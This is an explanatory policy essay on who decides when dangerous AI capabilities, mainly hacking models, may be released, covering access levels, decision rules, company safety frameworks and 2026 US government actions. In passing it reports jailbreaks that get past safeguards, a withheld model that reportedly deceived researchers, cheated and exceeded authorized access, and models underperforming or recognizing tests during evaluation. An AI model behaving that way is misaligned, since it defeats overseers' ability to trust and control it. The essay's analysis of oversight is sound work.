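# Who decides when a withheld AI capability is safe enough to release

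## What it means to withhold and release a capability

A withheld capability is something an AI model can do that its developer keeps from the public, wholly or in part, because it could enable harm. The leading example today is finding flaws in software. A model that helps a bank repair weaknesses in its code can also help a criminal break in through them, so someone has to choose who may use it. Until recently, developers made that choice largely on their own. In 2026 the US government began to take part, and nobody has published the standard used for the resulting decisions.

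In April of that year Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave a model with unusual skill at finding such flaws to roughly 50 partner organizations and kept it from everyone else. By early June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released a public version on June 9, switched it off three days later because of a government order, and brought it back on July 1 with a stricter filter. Its rival OpenAI meanwhile limited a new model to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In an analysis, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would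 make them safe enough to release."

The government finished a framework for such decisions in August. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished in mid-October. VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that by December the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, largely out of public view.

### The range of access

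Release is any step that widens access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats these steps as points on a range from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the range into seven levels, but four are enough for most decisions about dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
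|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Change it or shut it down | Google's Flamingo |
| Trusted access | Users whom the developer or a government has vetted | Monitor use, change the model, cut users off | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone, through servers the developer controls | The same, though with far more users to watch | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
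| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing about copies already downloaded | DeepSeek's R1 |

Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A developer can therefore open part of a model's ability to the public while reserving the rest.

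How many people can use a model depends on more than its release level. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which is what people have the money, equipment and skill to use. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight specialized chips at about $25,000 each. By contrast, a simple chat window can make a closed model usable by people with little technical skill, including those who mean harm.

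The levels also differ in what a decision body (the person, committee or agency whose approval a release needs) can take back. A developer can withdraw hosted access, meaning access through its own servers, within hours, but this can affect more people than intended. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Withdrawal also doesn't undo what users did beforehand, so an attacker who has already found a flaw still knows about it.

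A developer cannot fully recall open weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined users can keep or repost theirs, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but defenders cannot recover the lost time, during which an attacker may find a flaw in their systems.

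### Three separate questions

Public argument tends to confuse the separate questions of who decides, what evidence is enough, and how the rule may change. In the dispute over the June order, for example, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected to the evidence and the procedure. Officials had given only a verbal description of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and the company did not think such a finding could justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people.

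Choosing who decides does not set the standard for release. A company's safety team could demand very strong evidence, and a public agency could approve models with little scrutiny. The levels of access also do not determine who decides. Most schemes assume that the developer picks the level, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators administer the tiers.

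How a release rule may change gets the least attention. A rule can loosen because new evidence shows that the danger was smaller than people feared, because the people applying it have grown used to the risk, or because a competitor has moved first. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart unless someone wrote down the original standard and the reason for each change. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the presidential order behind the US framework, leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as having advanced cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark. If the director moved that threshold next year, the public would have no way to tell whether the reason was new evidence or convenience.

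### Two errors and the burden of proof

A decision body can err by releasing something dangerous or by withholding something safe. Unless the evidence improves, reducing one error increases the other. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is a small example of this tradeoff. The model runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. After the June order, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

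A mistaken release is easier to notice than a mistaken decision to withhold. If a released model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, investigators may trace the attack and ask who approved the release. If a withheld model would have found the flaw first, probably nobody will ever know. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to withhold too much. Companies, by contrast, have a reason to release too much. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a welfare model in which a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself.

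The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and it falls either on those who want to release a capability or on those who want to restrict it. It matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose testers spend a month with a model and find neither a serious danger nor convincing proof that it is safe. The developer must withhold the model if it has to prove safety, but can release it if the government has to prove danger.

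The burden of proof depends on the evidentiary standard, meaning the kind and amount of evidence that a release requires. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring proof of full resistance would stop releases altogether. Requiring officials to prove that a model will cause a disaster would be just as one-sided, because the proof would often come only when the disaster happened. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

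### A simple decision rule

The simplest way to weigh the two errors is to compare expected harm with benefit. Let *p* be the probability that release leads to serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *b* the benefit of releasing now. Then release if

*p* × *H* < *b*.

If the benefit *b* is 1 and the harm *H* is 1,000, release requires the probability of harm *p* to be below 0.1%. The expected harm is 0.5 at *p* = 0.05%, so the model passes, but 2 at *p* = 0.2%, so it fails. If a tester is 99% sure that the model is safe, the risk is still far above the threshold, because a 1% chance of harm gives an expected harm of 10.

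Developers cannot directly verify that the probability *p* of a release causing harm is below 0.1%. Being 95% confident of that would take about 3,000 repetitions of the same release, all harmless, and a real release happens only once. Decision bodies therefore have to infer *p* from tests, expert judgment and experience with earlier models, and these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

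Both *p* and *H* should count only the harm that release adds to what existing tools make possible, which is called marginal risk. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every model it tried, including older and weaker ones, could produce the attack demonstration that had worried officials. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to *p*. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each carry a 0.09% chance of disaster all pass the rule, and together they carry a chance of nearly 0.9%. Anyone who finds that total unacceptable, whatever the benefits, also needs a ceiling on overall risk.

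The rule also treats release as a single bet that nobody can take back or postpone. Relaxing either assumption changes the answer.

Suppose *p* is 0.5%. With *H* at 1,000, the expected harm is 5, and the model fails. If the developer instead offers the model only through its own servers, and can notice misuse and shut the model off before nine-tenths of the harm occurs, *H* drops to 100, the expected harm drops to 0.5, and the model passes. So the same model may be fit for hosted access but not for open weights. This calculation overstates the advantage of hosting where misuse is fast or hard to detect, and it omits the extra benefits of open weights, such as independent research and private use. To account for irreversibility, Commey adds a separate one-time cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies. Commey's baseline model applies that cost only to open-weight release.

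Waiting matters because a decision body may learn something in the meantime. A model with *p* = 0.05% again passes the rule with a net gain of 0.5, but this time its release would be irreversible. If the developer waits six months, it loses a fifth of the benefit, but by then it will know for certain from tests whether the model is dangerous. It can then release a safe model for a gain of 0.8 and hold back a dangerous one. Waiting is therefore worth almost 0.8, more than the 0.5 expected from immediate release, even though the model already passes the rule.

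Real tests miss things. If waiting costs *c* and the tests catch a share *q* of dangerous models, waiting beats immediate release roughly when

*c* < *q* × *p* × *H*.

Here *c* is 0.2 and *p* × *H* is 0.5, so waiting is better than releasing at once only if the tests would catch more than 40% of dangerous models. Tests that wrongly fail safe models make waiting even less attractive, and a delay without testing is a net loss unless defenders use the time to prepare. What testers learn can also become outdated. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast to develop AI, includes the possibility that safety knowledge loses value as capability advances. If it does, studying one model during a pause gives less protection against its successors.

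In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, with a decision before each one. The aim is to learn about the capability without giving up all of its benefits in the meantime. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a more cautious sequence, in which the provider first gives a few selected organizations access to a hosted model that it can easily update or shut off, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the risk is minimal.

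Who gets early access also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest between an attacker and a defender and compares immediate public release with a head start for the defender. The head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated cases, depending on the model. This result assumes the attacker stays one model generation behind during the head start, which would be false if the attacker stole the new model or already had an equally good one.

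### Two comparisons from biology

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species, usually so that a living cell will copy it. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, biologists worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and the US National Institutes of Health issued containment rules that it later loosened.

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to do harm. A study of what makes an influenza virus spread more easily may help both people who monitor outbreaks and someone who wants to start one. Reviewers have therefore had to consider whether journals should print the full methods.

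In both cases, experts were in roughly the position AI decision bodies are in now. The harm was unlikely but possibly enormous, there was little direct evidence, and delay had real drawbacks. The recombinant DNA rules are useful because they changed repeatedly, and we can check against later experience whether the changes were justified. Publication is the closer parallel to open weights, since nobody can take back a method once it is in print.

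The parallels have limits. Early fears about recombinant DNA mainly concerned accidents, whereas much of the concern about releasing AI is about deliberate misuse. Software and scientific papers can both be copied at almost no cost, but a paper's reader still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it, while a downloaded model can supply much of the skill itself. Rivals also matter more, because an AI developer has to wonder whether a competitor is about to release the same capability, which a biologist containing a risky organism usually did not. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

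## The case for letting the developer decide

Companies still make most decisions about withholding and releasing AI models, even in the US, where the government can now overrule them. They run the tests, define what counts as dangerous, build the safeguards and choose who gets early access. The reasons for leaving this to them are mainly practical, and some can be checked against the companies' record since 2019.

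### What the developer knows and controls

A developer can study a model for months before outsiders see it. Its staff know what went into training, can test versions without safeguards, and can watch how the model behaves when they use it for their own work. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a launch because of faults it had found in its own tests, before any customer had used the model.

Developers can also act quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the test results had come in over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It was already pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A government agency would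 first have had to learn of the results, find people able to interpret them and get access to the model.

Some of the danger arises before release. Thieves could steal a model that only employees use, and a model with access to its developer's computers could misuse that access. A body that only approves releases could not control either risk, so the developer has to make safety decisions during training no matter who decides on release.

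The developer of a hosted model can also restrict or withdraw it after release. This power helps only if the company is willing to use it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, it was obeying a government order.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, rather than being fixed, and that a careful company can lead others to follow its example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

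These arguments support having the developer gather the evidence more strongly than they support having the developer judge it. A developer that knows its model well still has a commercial reason to release it. The case for letting the developer decide therefore depends on whether its internal procedure can limit the influence of that commercial interest.

### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each follow a written safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies adopted these policies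 voluntarily, though lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, as the AI policy institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

To reach a decision, staff first test the model on tasks related to a particular harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra safeguards. The companies define these thresholds in words. For OpenAI, a model has critical hacking ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

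Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

No test measures such things directly, so staff have to judge how far test results carry over to the real world. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard this can be. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and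 more computing power normally multiply effective training effort by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), rather than 18.

In November 2026 Anthropic gave two answers on whether this threshold had been met. The system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, concluded that the model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing on November 10, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the filing is about the company's research and the system card is about a single model. The difference matters because Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report's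 public version omits important information. Under that wording, it is unclear whether the filing alone triggers this requirement.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply safeguards. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, these are classifiers to block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controls against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "high" capability, and also during development if the capability is "critical".

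At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on an argument from marginal risk.

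OpenAI's executives decide on the advice of an internal safety group, and its board can reverse them. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. So all three companies normally make the decision internally, and Anthropic's board usually hears about it afterwards.

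The public can see part of the developer's reasoning. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than it believes. Publishing the argument lets readers challenge a particular step, as METR later did, which they could not do if Anthropic had only announced that a model was safe.

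### What the companies have decided

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent text on many subjects, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It had little evidence for this beyond the quality of the model's writing. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5.

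By then, OpenAI had results from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use on its own. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, though this was only weak support for releasing the full model, since most people's experience was with the smaller versions.

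Meanwhile, two recent Brown University graduates published a full-sized replica of GPT-2 in August, so for about eleven weeks OpenAI was withholding a model similar to one people could already download. A developer can withhold its own model, but that doesn't stop others from building the same capability. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, concludes that staged release depends on coordination.

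Anthropic had a stronger reason to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its testers reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, its early-access program for defenders, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Tech Jack Solutions' *When AI Companies Self-Restrict Dangerous Models, Who Checks Their Work?* notes that no agency reviewed this decision or OpenAI's similar one that week, and that either company could reverse its decision.

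Before Anthropic expanded the program in June, the first partners had used the model to find flaws. This was good evidence of the model's value to defenders, but it did not show that wider access was safe. Anthropic relied on stronger safeguards for the public version, Fable 5.

Two other decisions to withhold a release came within three days of each other that autumn. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October, but its tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because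 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's decision is probably the best single piece of evidence for the developers' side, because the company gave up what it expected to be a major improvement, in a competitive market, over faults that outsiders could not have seen. The reported faults concern obedience and honesty, while OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The "bar" therefore seems to have included unwritten judgment as well as the published thresholds. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders would need comparable test results for both models to know whether it cleared the same bar.

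Google said on September 30 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" and give access only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If Google later releases Argon to everyone, outsiders won't be able to judge that decision unless the company explains what danger it found and what has changed.

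On November 9 Anthropic released its latest model in two forms, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's announcement, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The published evidence is mainly the system card. In seven months Anthropic had gone from choosing about 50 partners itself to taking open applications, so it now extends access to its strongest hacking tools one customer at a time.

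On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows its developers' intentions. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

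*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants an industry-wide waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter as long as he recommends.

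### When companies change their own rules

A company can revise the rules it sets for itself, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all done so. Anthropic's 2023 policy is now in its ninth version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI has replaced its original December 2023 framework once.

The most important change was to Anthropic's promise to stop. GovAI recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional promise and separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But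 it also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the change rested on a prediction about rivals rather than on new evidence about the danger.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations once it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait, if necessary, until it matches their protections. The most likely case may be that a rival is close behind and has weak protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it doesn't promise to.

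In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals, which lets it "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment. In a milder version, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

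Such clauses have a reasonable basis, since withholding a capability achieves less when a rival already offers it. But if one company relaxes a safeguard because it expects a competitor to release first, the competitor can then cite that release as a reason to relax its own. Both companies would have followed their rules, yet the public would have less protection than either set out to provide. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring the board and the trust to approve arguments based on marginal risk.

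The table below compares other changes. The reasons listed are the companies' own, and the last column shows what supported them.

| Change | Effect | Stated reason | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser | The short interval rushed the testers | Yes, a year of experience |
| Anthropic, October 2024: signs that a model can copy itself and survive on its own lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | The original level did not justify those safeguards | No, a revised judgment |
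| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion is no longer a tracked category | Looser | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | No, a narrower scope |
| Anthropic, May 2025: a security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse than theft | No, a new argument |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | It builds on the company's research | Yes, by Google's account |
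| Anthropic, July 2026: faster AI research does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser | A steady trend may simply continue | No, a clearer definition |

Experience supports some of the changes companies have made to their testing, but the changes that loosened safeguards or removed whole categories of risk rest mostly on argument. An argument can be right without new data, but it gives outsiders less to check, and they have reason to look closely when a change suits the company. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched its first model under that standard.

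The companies have also moved in opposite directions on similar risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and the blogger thezvi found that decision unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Anthropic excluded the most capable insiders from the threats its security standard covers, while Google DeepMind's 2026 revision added protections against insider threats, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This second comparison is rough because the two security standards differ. Still, if evidence were driving these changes, the companies would probably agree more.

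The wording of the safeguards has also become more general. Anthropic's early policy listed particular controls, while the current one mostly describes what a developer should be able to argue. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the framework for giving almost no indication of how sure the company has to be. General wording lets a company adopt better protections without rewriting its policy, but it also makes it harder to show that the company broke a commitment.

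Who makes the final decision has changed less. OpenAI's executives made it under the first framework and still do. Anthropic's board used to approve the company's evaluations in advance, but the company dropped this in 2024 because its best tests changed too often. In April 2026, however, it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework has a new section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

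### The companies' reply and the staff who left

The companies answer that their early rules were guesses. Anthropic says it set its original threshold for autonomous models partly to have some limit in place while it worked out what the threats were. Nobody in 2023 had much experience testing for such abilities, so it would be odd to treat those first rules as binding forever. A bad rule also uses up staff time that could go to better protections.

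Anthropic's review of its first year supports this up to a point. The company found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the delay had produced better tests. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. This is more serious, because a model that underperforms in testing can look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal in every case and may well be right, but it was assessing its own work.

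The same problem affects Anthropic's newer safety goals. In October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal led to useful work, and Anthropic published how it had measured success. But Anthropic both set the goal and decided that it had been met.

Anthropic is more open about changes than the US government is. It keeps its old policies online and publishes a dated log of revisions, usually with reasons, so critics can compare each change with the evidence, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark. Anthropic's board must also approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

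The companies' decisions in 2026 complicate the objection further. Anthropic weakened its written promise in February, yet it withheld Mythos Preview in April and delayed its next model in November. OpenAI kept its clause about rivals and still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. More capable models and public pressure may explain some of this caution. But the written rules were a poor guide to these decisions, and much depended on the judgment of a few executives, whose successors could use the same discretion differently.

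Some people who know these companies well have lost confidence in that judgment. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

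Their criticism, as reported, is mostly about pace and culture rather than any single release. It doesn't show that a company ignored its own test results. But it weakens the claim that internal review is enough, because such review depends on employees willing to object and executives who listen. A company could follow its release procedure exactly and still build dangerous models too fast, since it can use them internally long before releasing them.

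Anthropic does not defend company control as a permanent arrangement. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies with access similar to employees'. The company also writes in its policy that the best approach would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

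## The case for a government decision

Another alternative to companies judging their own products is to have the government judge them. Sexton (2026), of the center-left think tank Third Way, argues in *Check Before Launch* that the US already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Cars are a weak example, since US carmakers certify for themselves that they meet federal safety standards. By the time the proposal was published in August 2026, the government had blocked one company's models and delayed another's, without any law written for the purpose.

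### Why a government might decide better

Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no dealings with the company that made it. The earlier example of a release with a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 5 fails the simple decision rule, but it can still look profitable to the developer. If the developer keeps the whole benefit as profit, and lawsuits and lost business would cost it only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is 0.5. Stricter liability would narrow the gap between the developer's loss and the total harm, but no company can pay more than it owns. An elected government has to answer to the people who could be harmed, such as patients at a hospital that loses its computers, as well as to the company's shareholders.

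Governments also have information that companies lack. How much danger a release adds depends on what attackers can already do, and an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has built a similar tool or is trying to steal this one. Such knowledge could support either releasing the capability or withholding it. If hostile hackers already have it, for example, withholding it mainly hurts defenders. For this reason, Sexton wants evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

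Perhaps the biggest advantage is that a government can bind every developer in its territory. Companies have loosened their own rules partly because they expected rivals to go ahead anyway. A common rule would weaken that excuse but not remove it, because no US agency can tell a Chinese company what to publish. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce the same attack demonstration that caused the trouble over Fable 5.

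Under Sexton's proposal, labs would have to submit a frontier model for review before releasing it in the US, and they could not release a model that failed. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Each decision would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and testing would continue after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already tests models companies volunteer, could do the reviews, or the government could license private auditors to do them. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

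Sexton acknowledges that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act, while AI companies release new models every few months, and that a president who controlled releases could use that power for reasons other than safety. But the proposal does not specify how sure reviewers would have to be that a model is safe to release, or who would have the burden of proof when the tests were inconclusive.

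### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House considered compulsory testing in 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft, scrapped in May, proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The order President Trump signed on June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much milder. Most of its five pages are about defending government and private computer systems, and only section 3 deals with access to new models.

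That section gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed it. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

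The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order therefore puts the government ahead of even the earliest outside users, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

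A further clause bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper no developer needs approval under the order. The order also contains no standard for release. The classified threshold is a measure of a model's capability and determines only whether the framework applies to it. Section 3 does not specify what officials should look for during the 30 days, what they may do if they find it, or how a developer could object. Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also skilled at hacking.

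### The summer of 2026

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration imposed a license requirement under a different power. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched three days earlier. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the US, and the company took both models offline for everyone.

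The letter's stated concern was use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on June 16 (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the ban two weeks later. A June 26 letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license, and let its own foreign employees use the model again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place after his department examined "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5, the version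 with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. There is a case for allowing only the model with weaker safeguards, since Mythos 5 was going to a short list of known defenders and Fable 5 would have gone to anyone with an account.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. O'Brien put their number at roughly 20, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer.

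OpenAI said that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers during testing but fell below the company's "critical" threshold because it had not built a complete working attack by itself. The company called the limited preview a short-term step and said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

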